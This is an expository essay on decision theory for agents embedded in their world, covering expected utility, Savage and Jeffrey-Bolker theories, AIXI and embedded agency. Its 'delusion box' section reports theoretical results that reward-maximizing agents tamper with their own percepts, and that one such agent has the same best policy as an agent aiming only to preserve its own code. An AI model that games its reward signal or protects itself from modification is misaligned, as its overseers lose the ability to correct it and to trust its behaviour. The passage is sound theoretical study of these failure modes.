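# Defining utility and aggregating preferences for agents that are part of the world they act in

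## Utility, probability and choice from inside the world

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its choices will lead to. An agent is anything that has preferences and acts on them, usually a person but sometimes a government or a machine. The neighbouring field of social choice theory studies groups, and its central problem is how to combine many people's preferences into one ranking that can count as the group's. Both fields rely heavily on expected utility. Textbook versions of both also tend to picture the chooser as standing outside the world, forming a view of it and then acting on it.

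Real agents are physical parts of the world. Other people can predict them, their actions are evidence about what similar people do, and they have beliefs about their own future actions. None of this matters for many everyday decisions, but it matters a great deal for some, and decision theorists disagree about which parts of the standard theory have to change in those cases.

### Preference and expected utility

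Preferring A to B means finding A more desirable. The theory doesn't require preferences to be selfish; someone can prefer giving her money away to spending it. A utility function assigns numbers to the things an agent has preferences about, so that the probability-weighted averages of those numbers rank the agent's options, both certain and uncertain.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with a long walk and an umbrella. Suppose the walker gives rain a probability of 0.6. Staying dry while carrying the umbrella is worth 5 to her, getting wet 0, and staying dry with free hands 10. If she takes the umbrella, she gets 5 whether or not it rains. If she leaves it at home, her expected utility is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should take it.

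If the three numbers are instead 4, 2 and 8, the outcomes keep the same order, but taking the umbrella now yields 4 and leaving it yields 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so she should leave it at home. The spacing of the numbers therefore carries information that their order does not, which raises the question of what that information is.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the standard answer in 1944, using lotteries. Suppose the walker can either take a dry walk with an umbrella for certain or enter a lottery in which she either gets wet or walks dry with free hands. Her utilities determine the chance of the better prize at which she would be indifferent between the two. On the first set of numbers that chance is one half, because 5 lies halfway between 0 and 10. On the second set it is one third, because 4 lies a third of the way from 2 to 8. The second walker minds carrying an umbrella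 more, relative to how much she minds getting wet. If the chance of dry weather is 0.4, the first walker prefers to take the umbrella and the second prefers to leave it at home.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem states when such numbers exist. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* gives, an agent has preferences over a set of lotteries, and four axioms constrain them:

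- Completeness: the agent can rank any two lotteries, if only as equally good.
- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: mixing A and B with the same third option, in the same proportion, leaves the preference between them as it was.

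An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if some utility function on the outcomes represents the agent as maximizing expected utility. The function is unique except for its zero point and unit, which are arbitrary, as they are in the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales. Versions of expected utility theory differ in their axioms, and preferences are *coherent* in the sense of a given version if they satisfy its axioms.

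Not everyone accepts these axioms as demands of reason. Independence in particular has had critics since 1953, when Maurice Allais described a pair of choices in which many people violate it and see nothing wrong with doing so. Two limits of the theorem matter more for what follows than this dispute. First, the theorem takes probabilities as given, as they are for a lottery with numbered tickets, but the walker has to supply her own probability of rain. Second, the utility numbers cannot be compared between people. Two people might rank every option and every lottery identically, even though the options range from torment to bliss for one and from bad to slightly less bad for the other.

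The second limit complicates adding up the utilities of a group. The Pareto principle avoids this problem because it requires only that the group prefer one option to another if everyone in it does. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi combined this seemingly weak requirement with coherence to prove that group utility is a sum of individual utilities.

### Learning by conditioning

The walker's 0.6 is her prior: the probability she holds before she takes some observation into account. When she then looks out of the window, the orthodox way for her to learn is by conditioning. The probability of rain given a clear sky is, by definition, the probability of both together divided by the probability of a clear sky:

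P(rain | clear) = P(rain and clear) / P(clear).

Conditioning on a clear sky means adopting this ratio as the new probability of rain. Suppose she thinks the morning sky is clear on a quarter of the days that turn out rainy and on three quarters of the days that stay dry. Then the joint probability of rain and a clear sky is 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15, and that of a dry day and a clear sky is 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.30. The prior probability of a clear sky is their sum, 0.45, so the new probability of rain is 0.15 / 0.45, or one third. With the original utilities, leaving the umbrella at home is now worth about 6.7 and taking it is worth 5, so she should change her plan.

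The procedure has two preconditions. In the rule as formulated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, the evidence must have had a prior probability above zero, because the rule divides by that probability. And if learning is to lead the walker towards the truth, the truth should be among the possibilities she started with. This second condition, that the process generating the data is one of the agent's hypotheses, is called realizability. Both conditions hold so easily in the umbrella case that we hardly notice them.

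### The outside chooser and the embedded agent

This example treats the walker as outside the world, with her acts as free inputs to it. She has probabilities for rain and for clear skies, but none for taking the umbrella. Her decision doesn't affect the weather or give her any evidence about it.

In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) contrast two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, he can hold the whole game in his head, and he never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game. Emmy is an embedded agent, meaning that she lives inside the world she is trying to improve. She differs from Alexei in four ways: she has no fixed input and output channels, she is smaller than her world, she can reason about herself, and she is made of the same sort of parts as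 everything around her. Demski and Garrabrant stress that these differences overlap, but each complicates an assumption made in the umbrella example.

The missing channels make it hard to say what the utility of an act is. For Alexei, the game is a function from button presses to pictures, and choosing well means finding the press with the best result. The figure of 4 for leaving the umbrella came from a similar calculation, which takes an act and returns an average over outcomes. But Emmy's act is itself a fact about her world, and since she performs only one, it is unclear what it means for her to have alternatives. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (2026) describes her situation formally. Its joint model, inspired by embedded agency, describes a single stream of actions and observations with no outside input. Such a model can assign a probability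 to the agent's next action, but it has no input that anyone could vary to see what would have happened otherwise.

Updating is harder for an agent that is smaller than its world. Alexei can store every game he might be playing and rule out those that conflict with what he sees, but Emmy cannot store even one complete and accurate description of her world, if only because it would have to include a complete description of herself. Realizability therefore fails, and so do the guarantees that depend on it. Her probabilities may oscillate forever or settle at values that do not match the frequencies of events. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) formalizes the relation between agent and world by treating the environment as a computation that, among other things, simulates the agent.

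Enlarging the agent does not always help, either. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of an ideal learner, considers every computable environment but is not itself computable. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) concludes that if the environment may contain another agent running AIXI, the true environment is no longer among those AIXI considers.

Being smaller than the world also makes it harder to define Emmy's utility. She has to think in terms of coarse objects such as tables, friends and countries, and she cares about these objects. A better theory of the world may not include them, and she then needs a way to carry her preferences over to the new theory. Researchers call this an ontological crisis.

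Self-knowledge creates another, more surprising difficulty for conditioning. Suppose Emmy knows herself well enough to be certain that she will take the umbrella. Her probability of leaving it is then zero, so her probability of getting wet given that she leaves it is 0/0. The better she can predict her choice, the less she can use conditioning to evaluate the options she will reject, yet she needs some view of what those options would bring to have good reason to reject them. Perhaps nobody is ever completely certain of her own acts, and a little uncertainty does make the ratio well defined, but Demski and Garrabrant doubt that this is enough. The ratio can still be misleading. If Emmy would leave the umbrella behind only in a fit of madness, then conditioning on her leaving it means conditioning on the fit, and leaving it will look terrible whatever the weather.

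The last feature, that agents consist of ordinary parts, affects how preferences combine, because a part can have aims of its own. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that wants to save the world and sets up a sub-agent whose only goal is to make money. The sub-agent may then propose plans that make money but wreck the world. The whole agent therefore has to arrive at a single preference ordering, much as a committee has to arrive at a common position. Agents made of ordinary parts can also have copies or near-copies elsewhere, which makes it unclear where one chooser stops and the next begins, or how many sets of preferences there are to combine.

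A defender of the standard theory can answer that every theory idealizes, and that Alexei was never meant to be a realistic picture of a human being. Demski and Garrabrant grant that a theory can be illuminating even if no one could ever carry it out. But they deny that Emmy's problems are just Alexei's problems with less computing power. Emmy also has to work out what her options are and how to think about a world that contains her, which Alexei never has to do. Still, the defender is right about cases like the umbrella. The walker is as much a part of nature as Emmy is, but treating her as an outsider does no harm, because her taking an umbrella is neither a cause nor a sign of rain. When acts and states are independent in this way, the main rival definitions of expected utility normally agree. To see how they differ, we need a case in which acts and states are not independent.

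### The twin prisoners' dilemma

Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, uses such a case from the philosopher David Lewis. You and your twin must each act nice or nasty, and neither can influence what the other does. The table shows the payoffs, yours first and your twin's second. They can be sums of money but are simplest to read as utilities.

| | Twin acts nice | Twin acts nasty |
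|---|---|---|
| **You act nice** | 5, 5 | 0, 7 |
| **You act nasty** | 7, 0 | 1, 1 |

You and your twin feel no affection for each other, and each of you cares only about her own payoff. But you know that she thinks very much as you do, so whether you act nice or nasty, she will probably do the same.

In either column, you get more by acting nasty, 7 instead of 5 if your twin is nice and 1 instead of 0 if she is nasty. But two people who think alike will usually end up in the top left corner, which gives you 5, or the bottom right, which gives you 1. This conflict could not arise in the umbrella case. Here your twin's act takes the place of the weather, and your own act is a sign of it but not a cause. The same conflict can arise without a twin. Broome gives the example of a worker deciding whether to join a union. She saves the dues by staying out, however many others join, but she is much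 like the others, and if she joins, many of them probably will too.

The example also involves combining preferences. You both prefer the outcome in which both are nice to the one in which both are nasty, so by the Pareto principle the two of you as a group must prefer it too. Whether the principle also applies to your acting nice, taken by itself, depends on whether both of you can have preferences about a single person's act.

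Three positions evaluate the dilemma differently because they attach utility to different things. The first, which Leonard Savage's 1954 framework made standard, places the chooser outside the world. Outcomes have utilities, states beyond the agent's control have probabilities, and acts are free inputs that need no probability of their own. The second attaches utility to events, so "I act nice" is an event like "it rains", with a probability and a utility. Its formal theory comes from Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, and *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* (Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein, 2025) recommends it for agents that are part of nature. The third, which Abram Demski labels "reductive utility" and argues against in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020), assigns a utility to each complete physical configuration of the universe. The value of anything less than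 a whole world, including an act, is an average over the worlds in which it occurs.

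## The view that the chooser stands outside the world

Savage's *Foundations of Statistics* (1972, a revised edition of his 1954 book) sets out the outside view in detail. On this view, an agent assigns no probabilities to her own acts. Much of its appeal is that she avoids the division by zero that troubled Emmy, so she can evaluate an act she is sure to reject the same way she evaluates any other.

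### States, consequences and acts

Savage's example is a cook making an omelet. Five good eggs are already in the bowl, and a sixth, which may be rotten, must be either used in the omelet or wasted. The cook has three options.

| | Sixth egg is good | Sixth egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| **Break it into the bowl** | six-egg omelet | no omelet, five good eggs destroyed |
| **Break it into a saucer** | six-egg omelet, a saucer to wash | five-egg omelet, a saucer to wash |
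| **Throw it away** | five-egg omelet, one good egg destroyed | five-egg omelet |

The columns are *states*. A state describes everything relevant about the world, and an *event* is a set of states. The cells hold *consequences*. A consequence is anything that may happen to the person, including things that happen to others if she cares about them. An *act* is a whole row, or a function that assigns a consequence to each state, so two acts with the same row count as one act.

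Real decisions can involve more uncertainty than this, since the cook may not know whether one rotten egg spoils a six-egg omelet. Savage puts that uncertainty into the states as well. The egg is good or rotten, and one rotten egg would or wouldn't spoil the omelet, so the table has four columns. He handles decisions that lead to further decisions in a similar way, by including the later choices in the acts. "Break it into the bowl" becomes several acts, such as "break it into the bowl, and in case of disaster have toast". The cook then chooses once, and the policy she chooses covers everything she might later observe.

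### How preferences fix probability and utility

Savage starts from the cook's preferences among acts, so she doesn't need to start with any probabilities. He requires her preferences to satisfy a list of postulates, the first of which is that they are complete and transitive. Anyone who satisfies the postulates behaves as though she were maximizing expected utility, with a subjective probability for each event and a utility for each outcome (summarized in Binmore 2017, *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*).

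Suppose the walker with the umbrella can choose between a prize if it rains and the same prize if it stays dry. If she prefers the first offer, she must think rain more likely, and if she is indifferent, she must think the two equally likely. Broome explains that one of the postulates requires this test to give the same result whichever two outcomes we use, as long as one is better than the other.

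Adding ten coin tosses to the states lets us put a number on her probability of rain. There are 1,024 possible sequences, and if she doesn't mind which one wins her the prize, each has probability 1/1,024. If she would rather win the prize when it rains than on any 614 of the sequences, but would rather win it on 615 of them than when it rains, her probability of rain is between 0.5996 and 0.6006. More tosses narrow this range, and only one number is consistent with every comparison.

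Utilities follow by von Neumann and Morgenstern's method, because an act that pays out on a chosen set of sequences is a lottery with known chances. As before, only the zero point and the unit are left to choose. The expected utility of an act *f* is then

U(f) = P(s₁) u(f(s₁)) + P(s₂) u(f(s₂)) + …

with one term for each state. The probabilities in this sum are the same for every act. They are so tightly determined, as Broome points out, because the theory draws on a very rich body of preferences, in which any consequence may go with any state.

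### Small worlds

The omelet table leaves out nearly everything, including the cook. Savage considered worlds of many sizes, from a single egg to the entire history of the universe, and thought that in principle a larger one does no harm. A smaller one can also be accurate. "The brown egg is rotten" is a complete state of a world that consists of that one egg. In a world of a dozen eggs, it is a set of 2,048 states, one for each combination of good and rotten among the other eleven. The cook can use the smaller world by ignoring the differences between those states, without ruling any of them out.

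Savage uses two proverbs to explain why we can't always use the largest world. "Look before you leap", taken to its limit, means choosing one policy for the rest of your life in full detail. He calls this "utterly ridiculous" because the task is far beyond human powers, and we can't plan even a picnic that way. He interprets the opposite proverb, about crossing bridges when you come to them, as advice to choose a world small enough that you can look before you leap within it. He had no general rule for choosing such worlds and believed it might always be a matter of judgment and experience. Binmore complains that modern Bayesians ignore the restriction to small worlds and treat Savage's theory as the rational way to make every choice.

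The idea of a small world gives defenders of the outside view a good answer to the charge that nobody really stands outside the world. Leaving the walker out of a model of the weather is a judgment about relevance, and a correct one. But somebody has to make this judgment before the theory can be applied. Broome describes a related worry about consequences. One of Savage's examples of a consequence is a refreshing swim with friends, but a swim might end in cramp, and cramp might end in drowning, so the value of the swim already depends on probabilities. In practice we can usually find a sensible place to stop tracing what might follow, but it's harder to say where we should stop in principle.

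### The twin dilemma with one fixed probability

A follower of Savage has two ways of dealing with the twin prisoners' dilemma, according to Broome. She can refuse to apply decision theory to games, or she can treat her twin's acts as states. If she does the latter, her twin is nice with some probability *p*, and this number is the same whatever she herself does. The two expected utilities are

nasty: 7p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 6p

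nice: 5p + 0(1 − p) = 5p.

The figure for nasty is higher by 1 + *p*, so it is higher at every value of *p*. At *p* = 0.9, when she is almost sure that her twin will be nice, the figures are 6.4 for nasty and 4.5 for nice. At *p* = 0.1 they are 1.6 and 0.5.

The argument depends on using the same *p* in both lines. The defender does so because the twin's act is already beyond the chooser's influence. Using a high *p* for nice and a low one for nasty would treat the chooser's act as if it could influence her twin's. The defender can grant that twins who reason this way will probably both get the poor result, but still point out that neither could have done better by acting differently, given what the other did.

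The same structure appears in monetary policy. Broome's example is a government deciding whether to expand the money supply while the public tries to predict its decision. If the public expects no expansion, expanding raises employment and not expanding changes nothing. If the public expects expansion, expanding brings inflation and not expanding brings a depression. Expanding is better in both cases, and Broome reports that most authors who have considered the problem conclude that the government should expand. But if the public predicts well, expanding will lead to inflation, while not expanding would lead to no change.

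### AIXI as the same idea over time

A policy for a whole life is ridiculous for a human being, but it is what AIXI, Hutter's ideal learner, would choose. At each step AIXI sends out an action *a* and receives a percept, which consists of an observation *o* and a numerical reward *r*. The formula that Demski and Garrabrant give for its action at step *k*, when the last step is *m*, can be written in two parts:

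aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] × W

W = the sum of 2^(−ℓ(q)) over all programs q for which U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ.

In the definition of *W*, *U* is a universal computer and *q* is a program that takes a string of actions as input and returns a string of percepts. Each program is a hypothesis about the environment. Its weight halves with every extra bit of its length ℓ(*q*), so AIXI favours simple hypotheses. *W* is the total weight of all programs that would return exactly this history of percepts given these actions. The square bracket holds the utility, which is the sum of the rewards still to come. Working backwards from the last step, the sums in front of the bracket average over the percepts that might arrive, and the maxima select the best action at each step.

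Suppose one step remains and two programs fit the history so far, one 3 bits long and the other 5. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, which normalize to 0.8 and 0.2. Suppose also that the shorter program returns a reward of 1 for pressing the left button, the longer one returns a reward of 3 for pressing the right, and all other rewards are 0. Pressing left is then worth 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 and pressing right is worth 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, so AIXI presses left.

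In Savage's terms, the programs are the states, policies are the acts and histories are the consequences. Each program takes the actions as inputs, and AIXI assigns them no probabilities.

### Utilities without limits and histories that stop

The rewards in the formula are normally bounded and the sum ends at step *m*, so the result is finite. De Blanc (2018) proved in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* that an agent cannot use expected utility to choose its actions if it cares about an endless future and sets no limit on how good or bad that future could be.

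His theorem has three main assumptions. The agent's utility depends only on its infinite sequence of perceptions. Its prior gives every computable environment a positive probability, and a computable function puts a lower bound on each of these probabilities. Finally, utility has no upper bound, and for any number, an algorithm can find a finite string of perceptions that guarantees more utility than that. Under these assumptions, the expected utility of every policy is either infinite or undefined. If utility also has no lower bound, the expected utility of every policy is undefined.

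The proof uses the fact that short programs can output very large numbers. The largest number that any of the first *n* programs outputs before halting exceeds any given computable function of *n* for infinitely many *n*. De Blanc matches these numbers with environments that fit everything the agent has seen and deliver at least that much utility. The environments become less probable as *n* grows, but a computable function limits how fast their probability falls, so infinitely many of them contribute at least 1 to the sum.

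The St. Petersburg game is a simpler case of the same problem. It pays 2ⁿ units of utility if a coin first lands heads on toss *n*, so each possible toss adds 1 to the expected utility, which is therefore infinite. Broome notes that theories like Savage's rule out unbounded utility because otherwise one could construct such a gamble. The prior of de Blanc's agent already contains something like this gamble, so no one has to construct it.

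The agent could avoid this problem by considering fewer environments, or by valuing something other than its perceptions, in which case the proof doesn't apply. An uncomputable utility function can also work. For example, if the utility of a sequence is the length of the shortest program that produces it, utility is unbounded but its expectation is finite. De Blanc thinks the simplest approach may be to keep utility bounded, which guarantees that the expectation exists. A defender of the outside view can accept this without giving up much, since Savage's followers have had to bound their utilities anyway.

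Rewards are also a narrow way to specify what an agent wants. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) replaces them with any continuous utility function on histories. Continuity means that a long enough beginning of an endless history determines its utility to any desired precision. Without continuity, there may be no best policy. For example, an agent that gets 1 − 1/*t* for first pressing a button at step *t* should press it at some point, but would always do better to wait one more step.

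Some of AIXI's programs stop returning percepts after a while, and no algorithm can filter them all out, so the probabilities of the next percept may add up to less than 1. The original formula didn't require an interpretation of the missing probability, because the agent collects no reward from it. When we generalize to other utility functions, we have to decide what the missing probability means.

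The missing probability can be read as the chance that the agent dies. The history ends there, so the utility function must also give values to histories that end. The missing probability can also be read as ignorance, meaning that the program has failed to predict and anything might come next. On this second reading, Wyeth and Hutter give the agent a set of probability distributions that share out the missing probability in every possible way, and they value a policy by its expected utility under the worst of them. They express this value as a Choquet integral.

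The choice between the readings can reverse a decision. In an example from Wyeth and Hutter, action 1 always returns a reward of 1, while action 2 returns a reward of 2 but has a one-half chance of ending the interaction each time. The reward at step *t* is multiplied by 2^(−t). Always choosing action 1 is worth 1. Always choosing action 2 is worth only 2/3 if stopping means death. But if stopping means ignorance and the lowest possible reward is 1, the worst continuation still gives a reward of 1 at every step, so always choosing action 2 is worth 4/3. When the lowest possible reward is 0, the readings agree, because the worst continuation is as bad as death. When all rewards are negative, the death reading makes an agent suicidal, since ending the history stops the losses.

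Interpreting the missing probability as ignorance rather than death also has a technical advantage. If an algorithm can approximate the utility function from below, then an algorithm can also approximate the value of the best policy from below. Under the death interpretation, this can fail when some rewards are negative. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability corresponds to a real chance of death, but they concede that calling it ignorance doesn't justify assuming the worst.

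### Acts that nobody could perform

The omelet problem has two states and six consequences, so there are 36 functions from states to consequences. The cook can perform three of them. One of the other 33 produces a six-egg omelet if the sixth egg is rotten and destroys five good eggs if it is good. Savage's derivation requires the cook to have preferences about this act too. Broome's example is a gamble in which tomorrow's weather will be fine if a coin lands heads. A coin toss can't determine the weather, so anyone who ranks the gamble has to imagine a world with different causal relations from ours. Jeffrey saw the absence of such gambles as the main advantage of his own theory.

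A defender can treat the impossible acts as tools for measurement. People can bet money on almost any event, so bets that someone could really offer are enough to find most of the walker's probabilities. The remaining comparisons are thought experiments, which can be useful if the aim is consistency. That was Savage's main aim, since he wanted to use the postulates to check his own decisions.

However, Savage also thought it very important that decisions between acts should settle what a person prefers, at least in principle, and he distrusted answers to introspective questions. Decisions can't settle a preference between acts that no one could ever offer. I think the defender has to give up either some of the preferences or some of their connection with behaviour. This weakens the claim that preferences alone fix a person's probabilities and utilities, which has consequences for combining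 the preferences of a group. But someone who already has probabilities and utilities can still use them to compare the available acts.

### Damage to the chooser

AIXI's position outside the world causes problems when the world can alter the machinery that chooses its actions. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call the original AIXI a Cartesian dualist because nothing that happens in the environment can overwrite its policy. Suppose a hammer is about to fall on a machine running AIXI, though no real computer could run it. Every hypothesis AIXI considers takes later actions as inputs, and the formula fills them in with the best available actions, even for the steps after the blow. The formula cannot represent the possibility that the maximizing will stop or that some other process will pick the actions from then on.

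The defender can reply that AIXI only needs to represent the effects of the damage. One of its hypotheses is a program that ignores all inputs after the hammer falls and returns a reward of 0 forever. If programs like this have enough weight, AIXI will protect its hardware. The reply is correct but incomplete. It fits the death reading, which treats the end of the interaction as a permanent state of zero reward. But AIXI has never experienced its own destruction, so its history may fit a program in which the hammer is harmless equally well. Unless the fate of other machines provides evidence, which program gets more weight depends on their lengths. Variants of AIXI that also predict their own actions try to address this problem.

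Another reply moves the choice from the agent to its designer. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian note that computation takes time, so a chess program that always finds the right move is useless if it takes 10⁵⁰ times too long. They therefore ask which program would do best on a given machine in a given environment. The designer does stand outside the program, and can treat the machine's limits as part of the decision problem. This approach handles slowness and lack of memory well, but it handles physical damage to the machine less well, because in their definitions the environment responds to the agent's actions and sends it percepts but leaves the machine itself intact.

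### The delusion box

An agent can also interfere with the channel that delivers its percepts. Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* modelled this in 2011 with a "delusion box" between the agent and the rest of its environment. At each step, the agent's action includes a small program that the box uses to turn the true observation into the one the agent receives. At first the box passes everything through unchanged.

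An agent that maximizes reward will set the box to return the maximum reward, 1, at every step. It doesn't need to be sure that the box exists. Let *P* be the probability it assigns to the box existing, and let *r̄* be the average reward it expects if the box exists and it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth at least *P*. Leaving it alone is worth at most *P r̄* + (1 − *P*), which assumes perfect rewards in a world without a box. The agent will therefore use the box when *P* > 1/(2 − *r̄*). If it expects to earn half the maximum reward by leaving the box alone, the threshold is two thirds.

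Ring and Orseau argue that two other kinds of agent would also use the box: one that seeks certain observations, and one that tries to predict its observations correctly, since it can feed itself a predictable stream. An agent that seeks knowledge would avoid constant use, because it can learn nothing about the world behind the box from the box itself. They then let the environment rewrite the agent's code. In a simple case, the reward-maximizing agent then has the same best policy as an agent whose only aim is to preserve its own code, since an intact agent can always give itself the maximum reward. They support most of these results with informal arguments rather than formal proofs.

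Defenders reply that placing the chooser outside the world doesn't commit anyone to valuing percepts. Savage's consequences can be anything a person cares about. De Blanc's own theorem assumes a utility function on perceptions, but he calls this perhaps his most philosophically questionable assumption and compares it to caring about your perception of your family instead of your family. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* defends Bill Hibbard's 2012 alternative, in which the agent computes utility from its model of the environment. Such an agent gains nothing by tampering with its percepts, because in its model the tampering changes nothing it cares about.

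I find this reply convincing against the delusion box, which is an objection to a particular choice of utility function and not to Savage's framework. The reply requires the agent to have an accurate model. The answer on Hibbard's approach is that an agent with an inaccurate model has simpler problems, such as trying to dry its hair with a pistol. But the reply also requires the agent to identify, within its model, the things it cares about, some of which may be facts about the agent itself.

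## The view that utility attaches to events, including one's own acts

In 1965 the philosopher Richard Jeffrey published a theory that has no separate category for acts. The walker assigns a probability and a utility to taking the umbrella, as she can to other facts about herself, such as whether she will be in a good mood tomorrow. The mathematician Ethan Bolker supplied the axioms and proofs, so the theory usually carries both names.

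Herrmann and colleagues recommend the theory for what they call its richness and austerity. A theory is rich if it covers everything the agent can have beliefs about, including her own choices. It is austere if it never requires her to rank something she is sure cannot happen. Savage's framework is neither, because it assigns no probabilities to the agent's acts and includes gambles in which a coin determines the weather. One commenter on their essay replied that Savage's "states" and "acts" could be stretched to cover beliefs about oneself. Perhaps they could, but the impossible gambles are harder to remove because Savage's proof relies on them. Later proofs that avoid them need extra structure elsewhere.

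### No ultimate outcomes

Savage's refreshing swim with friends was an awkward "consequence" because its value depends on whether cramp follows. Jeffrey turns this dependence into the general rule. Let μ stand for probability and U for utility. If A and B cannot both be true, then

U(A or B) = [μ(A) U(A) + μ(B) U(B)] / [μ(A) + μ(B)].

Suppose swimming without cramp has probability 0.18 and utility 10, and swimming with cramp has probability 0.02 and utility −40. Then the utility of the swim is (1.8 − 0.8) / 0.2 = 5. This is the expected utility given a swim, in which case the probability of cramp is one tenth.

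The figure of −40 is itself an average. Perhaps one cramp in twenty leads to drowning, with utility −800, and the others do no harm and have utility 0. Drowning could be divided further in the same way. Bolker's version assumes that events are *atomless*, which means that any event can be divided into more specific ones. For example, a coin toss divides the swim into a swim on a day when the coin lands heads and a swim on a day when it lands tails. We therefore never have to decide which events count as outcomes. However, every utility then depends on the agent's beliefs. How bad she finds cramp, for instance, depends on how likely she thinks it is to drown her.

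Acts get their utilities in the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the advantage over Savage's theory with a smoker who is deciding whether to quit. She naturally thinks about how long she will live, but lifespans cannot serve as Savage's states, because their probabilities depend on whether she quits. Savage would need other states, such as her body's propensity to react to smoke, whereas Jeffrey can use the probability of a long life given that she quits. Savage also faces a deeper difficulty, because he wanted to infer an agent's beliefs from her preferences, yet whoever draws up the decision table must already know which states she considers independent of her acts.

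The drawback of Jeffrey's approach is that an agent seems to view her own options as a third person would. An act differs from other events only in that she has the power to make it happen. Some philosophers, including Isaac Levi, deny that she can sensibly assign a probability to an act while she is deciding whether to do it.

### The averaging and impartiality axioms

The theory starts with preferences among all events except the impossible one. These preferences must be complete, transitive and continuous, and must satisfy two further axioms.

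*Averaging* applies to events that cannot both happen. If the agent prefers A to B, then "A or B" must rank strictly between them. If she is indifferent between A and B, "A or B" must be as good as each. The swim satisfies this axiom, since 5 lies between −40 and 10. Averaging is much weaker than von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom, which covers mixtures of A and B in any proportion, because averaging combines A and B only with the probabilities they already have. Averaging by itself doesn't conflict with the preferences that Allais described.

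*Impartiality* is less obvious. Suppose the walker expects a parcel. She assigns utility 5 to getting it from her aunt, 5 to getting it from her uncle, and 20 to getting it from her sister. If the aunt and the uncle are equally likely senders, "it is from my aunt or my sister" is as good as "it is from my uncle or my sister". But if the aunt and the sister each have probability 0.1 and the uncle has probability 0.2, the first has utility (0.5 + 2) / 0.2 = 12.5 and the second has utility (1 + 2) / 0.3 = 10. The first is better because the sister's probability of being the sender is 1/2 given the first and only 1/3 given the second.

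We can therefore test whether two equally good events are equally probable by joining each to a third event that is better or worse than they are. Impartiality requires that if the walker is indifferent between the two resulting events for one such third event, she is indifferent for every such third event.

Jeffrey conceded that this axiom has little independent appeal: "The axiom is there because we need it". We can't see why the test measures probability unless we already accept the averaging formula, which the axioms are supposed to establish. Broome points out that Savage's test with prizes likewise presupposes expected utility.

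In *The Logic of Decision* (1998), a talk in Jeffrey's honour, Bolker explained what impartiality adds. For each utility level *x*, averaging and the background conditions guarantee a way to assign positive and negative numbers to events. The numbers add up over events that exclude each other, and an event's number is zero or negative exactly when the event is at least as good as *x*. Impartiality holds if and only if we can build the assignments for all levels from a single probability function and one other function. Without it, an agent may have orderly preferences that don't come from any single probability function.

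Bolker compared impartiality to Euclid's parallel postulate and called it a "thin disguise for fair coins and arbitrary gambles". This is a significant admission, because Jeffrey greatly valued the absence of gambles. The agent no longer has to rank gambles she thinks impossible, but the theory still needs an assumption to fill the role that gambles filled for Savage.

### Utility as a quotient

Bolker (1966), in *Functions resembling quotients of measures*, proved the mathematical result, and Bolker (1967), in *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability*, interpreted it for decision theory. Suppose the collection of events is atomless and *complete*, which means that it contains every "or" of events that exclude one another, even an infinite one. Then preferences that satisfy the axioms have a probability measure μ and a second measure ν such that the agent finds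 A at least as good as B exactly when

ν(A)/μ(A) ≥ ν(B)/μ(B).

The utility of an event is this quotient, U(A) = ν(A)/μ(A), so ν is utility multiplied by probability. Bolker describes it as discounted desirability. Like probability, ν adds up over events that exclude each other, but it can be negative. For the swim without cramp ν is 1.8, and for the swim with cramp it is −0.8. These add up to 1, the two probabilities add up to 0.2, and the quotient is 5 again. The formula for "A or B" follows because we add the numerators and denominators separately and then divide.

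The averaging axiom also excludes events of probability zero, because joining such an event to another would leave the other's utility unchanged. This is a problem for an agent who is certain which act she will perform.

### The same preferences with different probabilities

In Savage's theory, a person's preferences determine her probabilities completely. In Jeffrey and Bolker's theory they usually don't. Let us give utility 0 to the event that is certain to be true, such as "it rains or it doesn't". By Bolker's uniqueness theorem, in the simplified form that Broome uses, a second pair of measures then represents the same preferences if and only if there are numbers *a* > 0 and *c* such that, for every event A,

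ν′(A) = aν(A)

μ′(A) = μ(A) + cν(A)

U′(A) = aU(A) / (1 + cU(A)),

and 1 + cU(A) is always positive. The number *a* only changes the unit of utility. The number *c* does something new. If it is positive, it raises the probabilities of events better than 0 and lowers those of events worse than 0, and it changes the utilities to compensate.

Take an event X with probability 0.5 and utility 1, whose opposite has utility −1. Setting *a* = 1 and *c* = 0.5 gives the following figures.

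| | μ | U | ν | μ′ | U′ | ν′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **X** | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 2/3 | 0.5 |
| **not X** | 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | 0.25 | −2 | −0.5 |

The change is allowed if every event has a utility above −2 on the original scale. In that range U/(1 + 0.5U) increases with U, so the ranking of events stays the same. But under the first set of numbers the agent thinks X is as likely as not, while under the second she thinks X is three times as likely as its opposite and dreads the opposite more. Her preferences between events cannot show which set describes her.

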